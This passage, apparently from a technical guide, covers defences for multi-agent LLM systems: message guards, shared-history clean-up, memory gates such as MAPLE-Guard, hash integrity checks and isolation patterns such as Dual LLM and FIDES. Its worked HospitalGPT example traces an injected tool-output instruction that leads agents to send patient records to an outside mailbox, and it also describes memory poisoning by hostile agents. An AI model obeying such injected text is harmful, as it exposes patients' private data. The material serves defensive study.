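The wrapper should also keep a record of the actions it has denied. ClawSentry does this for each session so that it can detect the same request when it is reworded or made through a different tool. When Wang and colleagues removed this record, the attack success rate rose from 12.73% to 19.30%.

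### Choosing a response

The responses differ in how much of the original message survives.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | No rule applies | The detector has missed something |
| Mask | The harmful part has clear boundaries, such as an identity number | The task needed the masked value |
| Warn | The content is suspicious but useful | The receiving model may ignore the warning |
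| Return for correction | An honest agent has shared too much | Repeated attempts, or lessons for an attacker |
| Ask a person | Mistakes are costly and someone is available | Delay, and approval out of habit |
| Block | The message is hostile, or delivery would do the harm | A false alarm stops legitimate work |

If several detectors disagree, MAS-Guard applies the strictest verdict, which avoids the need for another model to settle the matter.

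A warning can only affect a model that reads it. AG2 Classic's optional code execution, for instance, runs code blocks regardless of any warning above them. Models may also disregard the warnings they read. Wang and colleagues compared three responses to a suspicious skill package on the same set of 60 cases. Attacks succeeded in 24.56% of runs with a warning, 10.53% with feedback during the run and 8.47% with a block. They argue that a warning comes too late if the agent has already read the attacker's text, and that the user's own request for the skill may outweigh the warning. The difference between warning and blocking is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between feedback and blocking is too small, since those percentages match 6 successful attacks in 57 runs and 5 in 59.

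Wen and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They compared a guard that returned only an error message when it blocked something with a second model that advised the agent, before it acted, on what it could share. With the advice, the agent kept 75.9% of protected items private, compared with 47.0% with the guard, and shared more of what it was supposed to share (86.9% against 82.0%). Some of this advantage may come from the timing rather than the advice, because the guard acted only after the agent had written its message.

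I think the two results are compatible. The agent in Wen and colleagues' simulation was doing its assigned task but lacked information about the limits, so guidance helped. In the ClawSentry tests, the agent had read hostile instructions that conflicted with the warning. Returning a message for correction therefore suits an analyst that includes too many fields in its reply, while an injected instruction calls for a block. Neither approach worked well against determined attackers. When Wen and colleagues optimised the attacker's strategy, such as by having it fake urgency or consent, the share of protected items that stayed private fell to 38.1% with advice and 19.6% with the guard. Further training on failed cases made the advising model much more robust.

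### What the receiver gets when a message is blocked

The receiving agent should get a short, fixed notice in place of a blocked message, such as "The safety filter withheld a message from outreach_admin (reason: instruction found in tool output). Continue without it, or report that this step failed." The notice should include the message's author, the type of problem, and what the agent can do next. It should not quote the blocked text, because that would deliver the content. It should also leave out the exact rule, because an attacker who can read the notices could use it to refine the next attempt.

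If the wrapper drops a message without sending a notice, the outcome depends on the kind of chat. In an AG2 Classic two-agent chat, each message triggers the next reply, so a dropped message gets no reply and the chat can end. The program that started the chat may then treat the task as finished.

When a wrapper drops a message, the group chat continues, but the receiving agent has a gap in its history. Suppose `outreach_admin` never receives the patient records and the planner then asks it to text "the two patients above". The agent may keep requesting the records, with the wrapper dropping them each time, until the chat reaches its round limit. Worse, it may invent the missing details.

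When the wrapper blocks a tool result, it should replace only the content and keep the message's structure and call identifier. Model providers' interfaces often require each tool call in the history to have a matching result, and they reject the next request if one is missing.

The sender needs a notice too. Its own history already contains the message, so its model will otherwise assume that the message arrived. (Removing copies that are already stored is a separate job.)

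A wrapper can also cause problems by changing harmless messages. For example, if it added "Checked by safety filter" to every message, AG2 Classic would not recognise the one-word message "TERMINATE" that ends a chat.

### The cost of checking every message

Suppose a chat has four agents and 20 messages, and each message goes to the other three agents. Checking each message once when it is sent takes 20 checks. Checking it for each recipient when it arrives takes 60, and doing both takes 80.

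If the detector also reads the conversation so far, the amount of text it reads grows much faster. In a chat of 20 equally long messages, the first check covers one message and the last covers all 20, so the detector reads 210 messages in total. With a separate check for each of three recipients, the total is 630. Running the three checks on each message in parallel limits the delay but doesn't reduce the cost.

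False alarms accumulate too. If each check wrongly flags a harmless message with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and false alarms are independent, the detector would interrupt about 18% of harmless chats with 20 checks and 45% of those with 60.

The 45% figure assumes that three checks on the same message err independently, which they usually don't. A pattern or a classifier with fixed settings always gives the same verdict on the same text, so if it wrongly flags the planner's copy of a message, it will also flag the other two agents' copies. The chance of at least one false alarm in the chat is then still 18%. An LLM judge may vary a little between runs, but its mistakes tend to come from the wording of the message, which is the same each time. The true figure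 for a repeated check is therefore between 18% and 45%.

If a detector catches 80% of attacks, three independent checks would catch 99.2%, but three identical checks would still catch only 80%. It is therefore better to check each message once and store the verdict. Checking it again for each recipient is worthwhile only if the rule depends on the recipient or the second detector works differently.

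Errors on different messages are also correlated, because agents quote each other. If a pattern for social security numbers matches an appointment number, it will raise a false alarm each time an agent repeats that number. False alarms therefore cluster, affecting fewer chats than independent errors would but interrupting each affected chat more often.

How rare attacks are also affects how a guard should respond to an alarm. Suppose 10 in 10,000 messages are harmful and the detector catches nine of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 100 harmless messages, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. A person reviewing these alarms will reject nearly all of them and may stop reading carefully. MAS-Guard has a "shadow mode" that logs the decision it would have made but still delivers the message, so a deployer can measure the false-alarm rate on real traffic before the guard can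 interrupt anything.

### Opaque agents reached through Agent2Agent

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 and transferred its governance to the Linux Foundation two months later. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, describes how a client agent finds a remote agent and delegates tasks to it over HTTPS.

The Agentic AI Foundation describes four kinds of object in the protocol. An Agent Card describes the remote agent and its skills, a Message carries a request or reply, a Task tracks longer work, and an Artifact holds what the task produced. All four contain text from outside the agent. A wrapper that checks only messages would miss an instruction injected into an artifact. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), a study of risks in agent protocols, notes that later agents may use or relay such outputs. The wrapper also needs to check the Agent Card if a model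 reads it to choose an agent.

Results can also arrive in several ways. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 has separate methods for sending a message, streaming a reply, fetching a task and subscribing to its updates. The wrapper has to cover each method the client uses. When a reply streams, the wrapper has to hold back text until there is enough to screen.

If the hospital replaces `outreach_admin` with a messaging company's agent, outgoing messages matter most, because the hospital can't retrieve a record once it has left. AG2's A2A client may also send more than the developer expects. AG2's *Overview* of its newer A2A module explains that an agent can treat the remote agent as if it were a model provider. Each call then includes the full conversation history, which AG2 attaches as a structured data part. If patient records appeared earlier in the conversation, the messaging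 company receives them with every call, but a filter that reads only the newest message's text would miss them because that text might just be "thanks".

According to AG2's *Client* guide, developers using the older code can use the remote agent like any other `ConversableAgent`, except that it supports only asynchronous methods. So a wrapper written for the synchronous `send` and `receive` would not intercept its messages.

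The wrapper can't rely on the message to identify its sender either. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for A2A tasks defines a role field that shows only whether a message went from client to server or the reverse. The deployer should take the remote agent's identity from the authenticated connection and look it up in a list of known agents. MAS-Guard can isolate an agent that is not on such a list.

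The A2A protocol does not fill the gap inside the remote agent. *Before the Tool Call* points out that A2A's guidance for companies requires agents to enforce authorisation before sensitive actions but does not specify how. The client cannot confirm that the remote agent enforces authorisation.

Kachuee and colleagues' tests give some idea of how much protection remains. They switched parts of MAS-Guard off in turn, using agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Terra. The attack success rate was 27.1% without a guard, about 22% with checks only at the agents' boundaries, 7.8% with checks only inside the agents and 4.8% with both. (None of the agents was actually opaque, so this is an approximation.)

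The average combines very different results for different types of attack. On ACIArena, a benchmark where malicious instructions spread between agents, boundary checks alone reduced attack success from 24.0% to 11.1%. On AgentLeak, they reduced it from 23.1% to 5.0%. The full system did no better on AgentLeak and only 0.1 percentage points better on ACIArena. Boundary checks didn't help on OverThink, where decoy text in retrieved documents makes a model do unnecessary reasoning. They helped only a little on Agent Security Bench, whose attacks include malicious tool results and poisoned memory.

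A wrapper is therefore a reasonable defence against harmful messages from an opaque agent, but it does little to protect the agent itself. To limit the damage if the agent is compromised, the hospital can send it only a name, a phone number and an appointment time for each patient. The hospital can also accept only "sent" or "failed" in return, which leaves an attacker almost no room to include an instruction.

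### One gateway for many frameworks

With ClawSentry's shared gateway, a company that uses several frameworks does not have to write and maintain a separate wrapper for each. A small adapter for each of four coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, Kimi CLI and Gemini CLI) translates the agent's events into a common format called a `CanonicalEvent`. Before an action, the adapter pauses the agent until the gateway returns allow, block or defer. After an action, it sends the result for review without pausing the agent. The adapters use hooks that the coding agents provide, so such a gateway can observe no more of an opaque agent than a wrapper can.

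The main benefit is that all frameworks share one set of rules, one log format and one memory of denied actions, and a new framework needs only a new adapter. Wang and colleagues tested ClawSentry with five combinations of coding agent and model on a benchmark of malicious skills. Attacks succeeded between 9.09% and 15.03% of the time, compared with 33.5% to 49.7% in the benchmark's published results without protection. On clean tasks with clean skills, the agents still succeeded 98.7% of the time.

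Translation also loses information. Wang and colleagues list an identifier, a session, a tool name and a general payload as the fixed fields of an event. Anything specific to one framework goes into a separate field called `framework_meta`. That works for a coding agent, where the main question is whether a command is safe. Screening a group chat also requires the author, the intended receiver and the order of speakers. The rule that only the analyst may send patient records to the outreach agent would depend on details stored in the payload or in `framework_meta`, so it would no longer work unchanged across frameworks.

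A shared gateway is also limited by what its frameworks have in common. Wang and colleagues found that mainstream coding agents offer no hook to withdraw or rewrite a tool result, so ClawSentry can report an injected instruction in a result but can't keep it from the model. AG2 v1.0's middleware may allow more, but a gateway would need AG2-specific rules to use it. The adapters also need maintenance, because if a new version of a framework adds a type of event that its adapter doesn't translate, the gateway won't receive those events or raise an alarm.

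Wang and colleagues did not test delegation between agents, or attackers who knew ClawSentry's rules. For a multi-agent system, ClawSentry's results support a shared decision point more than they support its event format. MAS-Guard's events include a sender and a receiver, so they are a better starting point for rules about who may send what to whom.

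## Protecting the shared chat history and shared memory

A wrapper can block a harmful message before delivery. If the message gets through, the framework stores it and sends it to a model again each time the manager selects an agent. In a 20-round group chat, a message from round 3 can enter the prompts of 17 later speakers. In automatic mode, it can also enter the 17 prompts used to choose those speakers.

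If an agent had a 5% chance of obeying the message at each of the 17 readings, the chance of at least one agent obeying would be 58% if the readings were independent, and probably lower if the agents shared a model. There is some evidence that the harm builds up. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of eight agents with persistent memory, three of them hostile. On three benchmarks, the share of tasks that undefended groups solved fell by 3.5, 9.2 and 19.5 percentage points between the first round and the third. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove that repeated reading caused the decline.

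Summarising a chat can make an injected command harder to detect. AG2 Classic can use a model to summarise a finished chat, and the default prompt in AG2's reference covers only "the takeaway from the conversation". In HospitalGPT, an injected command to send patient data to a Gmail address might become "Patient lists go to the records mailbox for checking". A detector that looks for commands would have little to match, and the next agent would read the sentence as an established fact.

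### Where the copies of a message are

AG2 Classic has no single history that a guard could clean. When the manager relays a message to an agent, `send` stores one copy in the manager's history with that agent, and `receive` stores another in the agent's own history.

If `outreach_admin` posts one message in HospitalGPT, and only the three working agents belong to the group, the copies are:

| Location | Copies | Where the text can go next |
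|---|---|---|
| The group's own record | 1 | The choice of the next speaker, saved transcripts |
| `outreach_admin`'s history | 1 | Its next model call |
| The planner's and the analyst's histories | 2 | Their next model calls |
| The manager's histories with the three agents | 3 | Any summary or export made from them |
| The result object and summary of the chat | Varies | The program that started the chat, or the next chat |
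| Long-term memory, such as Teachability memos | Varies | Later sessions, possibly with other agents |
| Logs and cached model responses | Varies | Debugging tools, or a repeated model call |

Within the chat, a group of $n$ agents therefore holds $2n+1$ copies, which is 7 for three agents and 21 for ten. This count follows from how the send and receive methods work, but hooks, nested chats and changes between releases can alter it. A developer can check the count in an installed version by posting a unique phrase and searching every list and store for it.

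The example configuration in AG2's guide to resuming chats sets a `cache_seed`, which makes AG2 save model responses and reuse them for identical requests. A response influenced by the poisoned message can therefore remain in the cache after the chat ends.

AG2 v1.0 replaces group chats with a central hub and channels. According to AG2's migration guide, the hub holds the state and the audit record. This makes it a better place for a guard than a set of separate lists. But audit and replay apply to one channel at a time, so an investigator who replays a single channel may miss text that arrived through another. Restarting the hub would not remove a poisoned message, because conversations survive a restart, according to AG2's *Multi-Agent* page.

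### A poisoned message from round 3, found in round 7

Suppose HospitalGPT also has an email tool and a shared memory, and each round adds one message. A guard on tool calls detects the attack only when an agent tries to send the email.

| Round | What happens | What to do after detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner proposes a plan | Keep |
| 2 | The analyst posts the two patient records | Keep |
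| 3 | `outreach_admin` posts a reminder with the injected sentence attached | Remove every copy |
| 4 | The planner writes "Next, send the patient list to the records mailbox" | Discard, because it repeats the instruction in new words |
| 5 | The analyst looks up more patients and saves the mailbox address to shared memory | Discard the message and quarantine the memory entry |
| 6 | `outreach_admin` posts another reminder, which looks normal | Discard, and check whether any text message went out |
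| 7 | `outreach_admin` requests an email containing the patient list, and the guard blocks it | Discard the request and keep the block |

A later message is suspect if the step that produced it had the poisoned message, or another suspect message, in its input. Here, all messages from round 4 onward are suspect because of the broadcast. If each agent had a separate history, far fewer messages could be suspect.

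A suspect message may be harmless. The reminder in round 6 may be what the agent would have written anyway. But reading it can't show whether this is so, because the injected sentence could have led the agent to leave out a patient. Repeating the step from a clean history usually takes less work than proving that the old result is sound.

Deleting the message from round 3 would leave the planner's paraphrase in every agent's history and the mailbox address in shared memory. The agents could then resume the attack without the original text. In their survey of agent security, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, warn that shared memory makes rollback much harder than in a single-agent system. Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes the paraphrases along with the original, as long as the checkpoint covers the memory too. In this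 case the procedure would be:

1. Stop the chat and block outgoing tool calls.
2. Save the full record for investigation, somewhere the agents can't read it.
3. Choose a checkpoint from before the poisoned message entered, which here means the end of round 2. A checkpoint from just before the detection, at the end of round 6, would still contain the attack.
4. Disable the SMS tool or remove the injected sentence from its output. Otherwise the tool will return the sentence again in the new run.
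5. Create the agents afresh and load only the first two messages.
6. Restore the shared memory, context variables and summaries to the same point, and clear the cache.
7. Compare the log of real-world actions with the remaining plan, so that patients don't receive the same reminder twice.

AG2 Classic supports the fifth step. According to AG2's *Resuming a Group Chat*, the manager's `resume` function takes a saved list of messages and uses it to prepare the group chat, the manager and the agents. The new objects have to match the original group. The list contains only the conversation, so the developer has to restore everything in the sixth step separately.

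AG2 Classic's experimental "clear history" command is a poor substitute. It lets a person clear the agents' histories from within the chat, and AG2's reference describes a version that keeps a chosen number of the most recent messages. Keeping the last four messages here would delete the clean plan and patient records along with the injected sentence, but preserve all four suspect messages.

Rollback also discards four rounds of the group's work, some of it probably useful, and it cannot recall an email that has already been sent. If the guard had found the sentence in round 3, before any other model read it, deleting all the copies would have been enough.

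### The order of the checks

An entry can pass a check when an agent writes it and become dangerous later, for example when it moves to a store that more agents can read. A system with persistent memory therefore needs checks at several points:

1. Before writing. In a group chat, this check belongs in the manager, before the broadcast creates the other copies. Microsoft's reference for the older AutoGen code shows that `GroupChat.append` receives both the message and its speaker, so a check there can also record the author. The method converts the content to text, so a guard that needs the original structure should inspect it first.
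2. Before promotion to long-term memory. An entry that only one agent or one chat could read is about to become available to other agents or later sessions. This check can be the strictest, because few messages need to outlast their task. The hospital might keep a patient's preferred contact time and refuse to promote anything that contains an address or an instruction.
3. Before another agent reads the entry. The guard checks whether this agent may see it for the current task. The agent's rights may have changed since the write, and the detector may have improved. In AG2 Classic, `process_all_messages_before_reply` can filter the list before the model call. Maris, the system by Cui and colleagues, applies its rules to each recipient at delivery.
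4. After detection. The guard quarantines the entry and everything derived from it, and starts the clean-up. Until that finishes, the read check should refuse all of these entries, because a copy may remain in a store that nobody has searched yet.

The read check matters even if the write check is very good, because some entries are harmless to store but wrong for a particular agent to read. It shouldn't be the only check, because a summary may have replaced the original message by the time an agent reads the memory.

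### Provenance labels

A provenance label records where an entry came from. For the mailbox address that the analyst saved in round 5, it might look like this:

```
text:      "Records mailbox for patient lists: ..."
author:    data_analyst
source:    output of the SMS tool
parents:   message-3, message-4
verified:  no
readers:   outreach_admin
expires:   end of this chat
```

The analyst is an honest agent and wrote the entry, but the address in it came from a tool that an attacker had tampered with. A rule that trusted every entry by the analyst would let the address through. The list of parents also lets a clean-up program find suspect entries automatically after an attack by following the links forward from message 3.

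The framework has to write the label, because an injected sentence could tell a model to mark the text as verified. The label must also carry over when an agent summarises or copies an entry. If the summary gets a new label with only the summariser's name, the record no longer shows the untrusted source.

In a group chat, full inheritance soon labels every new entry untrusted, because one untrusted message enters every later prompt. The label then no longer separates trusted entries from untrusted ones, so deployers need a way to clear it. A person can approve the entry, or fixed code can reduce it to "sent" or "failed".

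A content score can't replace these labels, because the right to read an entry depends on the reader. A correct patient record contains no attack, so an injection detector should give it a score near zero, even when the reader is the planner. The same statement, such as "the records mailbox has changed", may be true if it comes from the hospital's directory and part of an attack if it comes from a tool result.

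### How MAPLE-Guard controls memory

Xiong and colleagues built MAPLE-Guard, which combines labels, a risk score and fixed rules, to defend against what they call memory-link poisoning. In this attack, a hostile agent writes a note that looks like useful experience, such as a "validated" way to answer a certain kind of question. The system later promotes the note to shared memory, and an honest agent retrieves it during another task. The two agents may never have exchanged a message.

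The attacker can write such notes through ordinary work or place them directly in a store it can reach. It can't change other agents' private memories or the guard's own data, and in most tests it doesn't know about the guard.

The risk score $r$ is a weighted sum of eight signals, each between 0 and 1:

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{8}w_k r_k$$

Provenance has a weight of 0.24 in the score, and lineage, which counts markers such as a handoff between agents, has 0.20. The other signals are claims of past success (0.14), instruction-like wording (0.14), links to a particular answer option (0.12), trigger phrases (0.10), repeated answers among the retrieved memories (0.04) and distrust of the agent that wrote the entry (0.02). Fixed rules and text patterns compute the score without calling a model. Text patterns are fragile, and Xiong and colleagues disclose that three of theirs can't match because the code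 converts the text to lower case and then looks for capital letters.

| Gate | Main tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Secrets or credentials, a score of at least 0.50 with signs of a risky origin, instruction-like text | Reject, quarantine, add a warning or allow |
| Promotion | A score of at least 0.34, an external source, trust below 0.62 | Quarantine or share |
| Retrieval | A score of at least 0.48, inactive status, a reader outside the permitted scope | Leave out of the prompt or include |
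| Reuse by another agent | Permitted scope and active status | Block or allow |

The injected sentence in HospitalGPT shows why MAPLE-Guard needs rules besides the score. Suppose the provenance signal is at its maximum of 1, the lineage signal is 0.18 because of one marker, none of the text patterns match, and the agent that wrote the entry has the default trust of 0.5. The score is then

$$0.24\times1+0.20\times0.18+0.02\times0.5\approx0.29$$

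This is below even the promotion threshold. The separate rule against external sources would still keep the sentence out of shared memory.

In the main experiments, each group had eight agents, including three attackers, and worked for three rounds. Xiong and colleagues used 200 tasks per run and repeated most conditions 15 times for each of three communication patterns. They compared MAPLE-Guard with several other defences, including PIGuard, a classifier that they adapted to screen memories at retrieval. With Gemma 4 31B as the agents' model, the results were:

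| Benchmark | No defence: solved / damaged | PIGuard: solved / damaged | MAPLE-Guard: solved / damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 22.0% / 75.1% | 14.7% / 55.6% | 56.2% / 5.8% |
| LongMemEval (long user histories) | 38.2% / 67.8% | 55.4% / 4.1% | 42.3% / 0.7% |
| AppWorld (tasks in apps) | 24.1% / 68.8% | 24.8% / 0.3% | 95.3% / 0.0% |
| CSQA (common-sense questions) | 75.1% / 28.7% | 78.5% / 22.5% | 78.7% / 21.8% |
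| InjectAgent (attacks through tools) | 14.8% / 84.4% | 60.5% / 32.3% | 33.3% / 56.1% |

"Solved" is the share of tasks with enough correct answers. "Damaged" is the share of honest agents' final outputs for which the agent retrieved a poisoned memory and failed the task. A guard that blocked every memory would bring the damage to zero, so both figures are needed to judge a guard. For example, PIGuard almost eliminated the damage on AppWorld, but the groups solved hardly any more tasks than without a defence. Neither figure measures whether the attacker got the answer it wanted.

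MAPLE-Guard also did well with the second model, Qwen3.5-122B, where damage was 0.3% on MMLU, 0.9% on LongMemEval and 0.2% on AppWorld. When there was no attack, the guard lowered the share of solved tasks by at most 1.5 percentage points on any benchmark with either model, and often raised the share.

A controlled comparison on AppWorld with Gemma tested whether the earlier gates add anything to a check at retrieval. The full guard and a retrieval-only version used the same labels, risk score and feedback. Gemma solved 88.4% of tasks with 0.1% damage under the full guard, compared with 65.0% and 21.6% under the retrieval-only version. On LongMemEval, the promotion gate mattered most. Removing it lowered the share of solved tasks from 73.6% to 60.0% and raised damage from 0.9% to 14.5%. These results support checking entries before they reach a shared store.

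The guard also relied on feedback that few real systems would have. After each task, the test program compared the answer with the correct one and adjusted the trust in every memory the agents had used. When Xiong and colleagues removed this feedback but kept all four gates, the AppWorld results worsened to 67.7% solved and 16.3% damage. These results were close to those of the retrieval-only version, which still had the feedback. A hospital without an answer key should expect results nearer to these than to the headline figures, although tests or user corrections could replace some of the feedback.

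Larger groups are also a concern, because in a stress test with a fixed share of attackers, damage fell only from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50. Combining defences looks more promising. With Gemma on LongMemEval, the system solved 69.6% of tasks when PIGuard and MAPLE-Guard were used together, more than with either alone, and damage was 1.7%.

### What a hash of the history proves

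MAPLE-Guard assumes that nobody can forge its labels, and a checkpoint is useful only if nobody has altered it. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) analyses what integrity checks can guarantee for stored conversations. It cites a study by Kaya and colleagues of 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites in total. Eight of them transmitted conversation histories without integrity protection, and forged histories made prompt injection three to eight times as successful.

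The basic check uses a cryptographic hash function $h$, which turns a text of any length into a short digest. At the end of turn $t$, the system saves the history $H_t$ and its digest $d_t=h(H_t)$. Before the next model call, it computes the digest of the stored history $H'_t$ again. If

$$h(H'_t)\neq d_t$$

the system discards the history and restores the last saved version that passed the check.

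This works because, with a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same digest. Any change to the stored history therefore makes the check fail, while an unchanged history always passes. The result doesn't depend on the model or the meaning of the text, but the check does require a trustworthy orchestration layer and digests that the attacker can't overwrite, since an attacker who can replace both the history and its digest can pass the check.

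The coverage theorem extends this idea by sorting attacks by what the attacker has to change. The hash covers changes to the stored history. For retrieved documents and tool results, a second check compares each item's recorded source, role and time with a trusted registry. The theorem's wording suggests that this check covers every attack through this content, but the proof covers only items with missing or inconsistent records. It doesn't cover documents from a genuine source that an attacker has taken over, because their records are still valid.

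Giovanny and colleagues argue informally that no filter outside the model can detect every harmful instruction in the current prompt without false alarms. They claim that a filter can't observe any difference between two differently worded prompts that have the same effect on the model. This isn't convincing, because the wording is an observable difference. The argument does hold for identical wording, since a filter that reads only the text can't distinguish an administrator's sentence from the same sentence written by an attacker.

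The hash check would not detect the attack in rounds 3 to 7. The injected sentence arrives through an ordinary `send`, so the system includes it in the next digest, and the history passes the check in every later round. Giovanny and colleagues state that integrity doesn't imply truth. The check would confirm that both the round 2 checkpoint and the poisoned round 6 checkpoint were unaltered, so choosing which one to restore requires the labels or an investigator.

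If a guard masks phone numbers only in the planner's copy of a group chat, the planner's history needs its own digest. The framework also has to compute a new digest whenever it legitimately shortens or summarises a history. The digest should cover the provenance labels as well as the text, or an attacker could change "verified: no" to "verified: yes" without triggering the digest check.

Giovanny and colleagues tested eight types of defence in 3,249 sessions with three model families. Each session had 15 turns, with a false claim inserted at turn 5. The hash check detected all 126 altered histories for each model, with no false alarms. This result is mathematically guaranteed, so it mainly confirms that the code works. Four standard defences against prompt injection, such as marking data with delimiters, detected only 10% of the altered histories and flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions.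 Each session involved a single model, so the results don't measure how a false claim spreads between agents.

The theorem also does not cover attacks that combine several harmless-looking entries. The entries might be a notice that the records office has a new mailbox, the mailbox's address, and a statement that the office checks all patient lists. Each can have a valid digest and a genuine source, and none of the checks raised an alarm in 120 such sessions. Giovanny and colleagues also cite experiments by Lin and colleagues in which such attacks on agent memory succeeded 75.0% of the time and existing memory guards reduced their success by only 14.9%.

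The read check has the best chance of catching such an attack, because it can examine together all the entries an agent is about to receive. It will need careful testing on ordinary traffic, since harmless entries can form similar patterns. Giovanny and colleagues cite one detector of suspicious behaviour over time that separated attacks almost perfectly in evaluation but flagged nearly all harmless sessions that unfolded in a similar way to the attacks.

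## Isolating agents from one another

In the seven-round attack on HospitalGPT, one injected sentence made every later message suspect because every agent read everything. Isolation limits how far such a sentence can spread and what an agent that obeys it can do. A developer can build isolation in from the start, which works even if nobody detects the attack, or quarantine an agent after an alarm. Quarantine doesn't restrict normal collaboration, but the alarm must be correct and early.

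### Four levels of isolation by design

The usual measures, from weakest to strongest, are limits on which agents may speak to each other, separate histories, separate tools and credentials, and separate processes. The weaker measures are still needed alongside the stronger ones. For example, an agent in its own sandbox still sees every social security number if the manager broadcasts the patient records.

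Limits on which agents can message each other have to cover indirect routes. If the hospital forbids `outreach_admin` to write to `data_analyst`, the injected sentence from the SMS tool can't go directly to `data_analyst`, which can query the patient database. It can still get there through the planner, which might repeat the instruction in its own words, as it did in round 4. The developer has to check which agents a message could reach through any chain of permitted links. The limits also have to control who receives each message, since AG2's transition graph controls only the order in which agents speak.

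With separate histories, each agent receives only what its task needs. The planner gets "two patients found", so it can't leak the patients' social security numbers. `outreach_admin` gets names, phone numbers and appointment times, and an injected instruction could still make it pass on the phone numbers. Fixed message formats make separate histories easier to enforce. In Maris, Cui and colleagues let agents send only messages with named and typed fields, such as a patient count that must be an integer. This stops instructions from being sent in the integer fields, but they can still be sent in text fields such as a patient's name.

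Giving each agent its own tools and credentials limits what it can do with the data it has. If `outreach_admin` has no email tool, it can't send the records to the Gmail address even if its model follows the injected sentence. It could still ask the analyst to look up more patients, and the lookup would succeed because the analyst's credential is valid. The analyst would then be what computer security calls a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of a less privileged one. Hiding a tool from a model doesn't disable the tool, so the service behind it has to check the credential. In AG2 Classic, an agent that runs tools for others also has to check who made each request.

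The agents in an AG2 Classic chat normally share one Python process, and often one user account on the machine. Code that `outreach_admin` writes and runs there might read the analyst's database password from a file or an environment variable. Separate processes or sandboxes prevent this if each has its own files, network rules and secrets. They don't block harmful text in a permitted message, so `outreach_admin` could still post the injected sentence to the group.

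None of these measures has to recognise an attack, so a better-worded injection doesn't weaken them. Jing and colleagues suggest that partitioning memory, separating privileges and monitoring the connections between agents may be more durable than generic prompt filtering alone.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Some model still has to read the untrusted text. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed giving that job to a model that can't act on it. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries values between them. Willison's example is an email summary. For a patient's reply to a text message, the steps would be:

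1. The privileged model asks for the latest reply. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and tells the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller puts the reply into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model writes "Latest reply: $VAR2", and the controller fills in the summary on the admin's screen.

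An instruction in the patient's reply therefore never reaches a model with tools. Willison allows one exception to the rule that the privileged model sees only names. If the quarantined model must choose from fixed categories, such as "confirm", "cancel" and "other", the controller can verify that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. Willison also describes a related pattern called map-reduce, which gives each untrusted file to a separate sub-agent that answers only true or false. An injection in one file can then change only the answer for that file.

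Willison calls his proposal "pretty bad". It makes the software more complex, and a single mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model breaks the isolation. An attacker can also use the summary to deceive the person who reads it, for example by asking the admin to paste encoded patient data into a website.

The pattern is also weak when the quarantined model extracts a value that the privileged model acts on, such as a phone number. An attacker can supply the number, and the privileged model will use `$VAR2` as the recipient without seeing the number it contains. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system addresses this kind of problem. Willison explains that it turns the user's request into steps in a Python-like language and checks each step's inputs and outputs, so that data goes only to the right places.

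### How FIDES hides values

FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, attaches two labels to every value. An integrity label marks the value as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label can list who may read it. When a new text draws on several values, it is untrusted if any of them is, and only readers with access to all of them may read it. If the analyst and `outreach_admin` may read a patient record, and the planner and `outreach_admin` may read the appointment list, then a text based on both has the readers

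$$\{\text{analyst},\text{outreach}\}\cap\{\text{planner},\text{outreach}\}=\{\text{outreach}\}$$

Suppose the hospital has a planner protected by FIDES and a separate tool, `send_sms`, that sends what the SMS-writing tool composes. The injected sentence would then take this path:

1. The admin's request enters the planner's conversation, which has the label "trusted".
2. The planner calls the SMS-writing tool. The reminder comes back with the injected sentence attached and the label "untrusted".
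3. Adding this text would make the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES stores it in a variable instead and shows the planner only a name, such as `#write_sms_0`. If the text were trusted, the planner would see it in full.
4. The planner requests `send_sms`, with a patient's number as the recipient and `#write_sms_0` as the message.
5. FIDES replaces the name with the stored text and keeps its label.
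6. Ordinary code checks the labels against a policy and runs the tool if the call passes. A suitable policy requires the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted, but accepts an untrusted message text.

The sentence can't make the planner send an email, because the planner's model never reads it. It still reaches the patient in the text message. The hospital could require the message text to be trusted too, but it would then have to write the reminders without that tool.

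When the planner needs information about a hidden value, it can ask a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. FIDES records that form in the answer's label. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of influence, so a policy may let the planner read it. But twenty such answers allow about a million combinations, and even a single "yes" is dangerous if it triggers a payment.

Costa and colleagues prove that the labels can block direct flows of confidential data to places where an attacker could read it. The proof doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from the order of tool calls. If the planner calls an oncology booking tool for one patient, anyone who can observe the call learns something about the diagnosis. The proof also excludes timing and network packet sizes.

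### Tasks that become hard

Hiding data causes little trouble if the planner can choose all its steps in advance. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent. Let $D$ be the possible states of the data and $S(d)$ the sequences of tool calls and final responses that solve the task when the data are $d$. A task is data-independent if

$$\bigcap_{d\in D}S(d)\neq\varnothing$$

so at least one sequence works whatever the data contain. Sending the same reminder to a stored patient list is data-independent if the tool accepts the whole list. Reading the patients' replies and doing what they ask is not, because one patient may want to cancel and another to reschedule.

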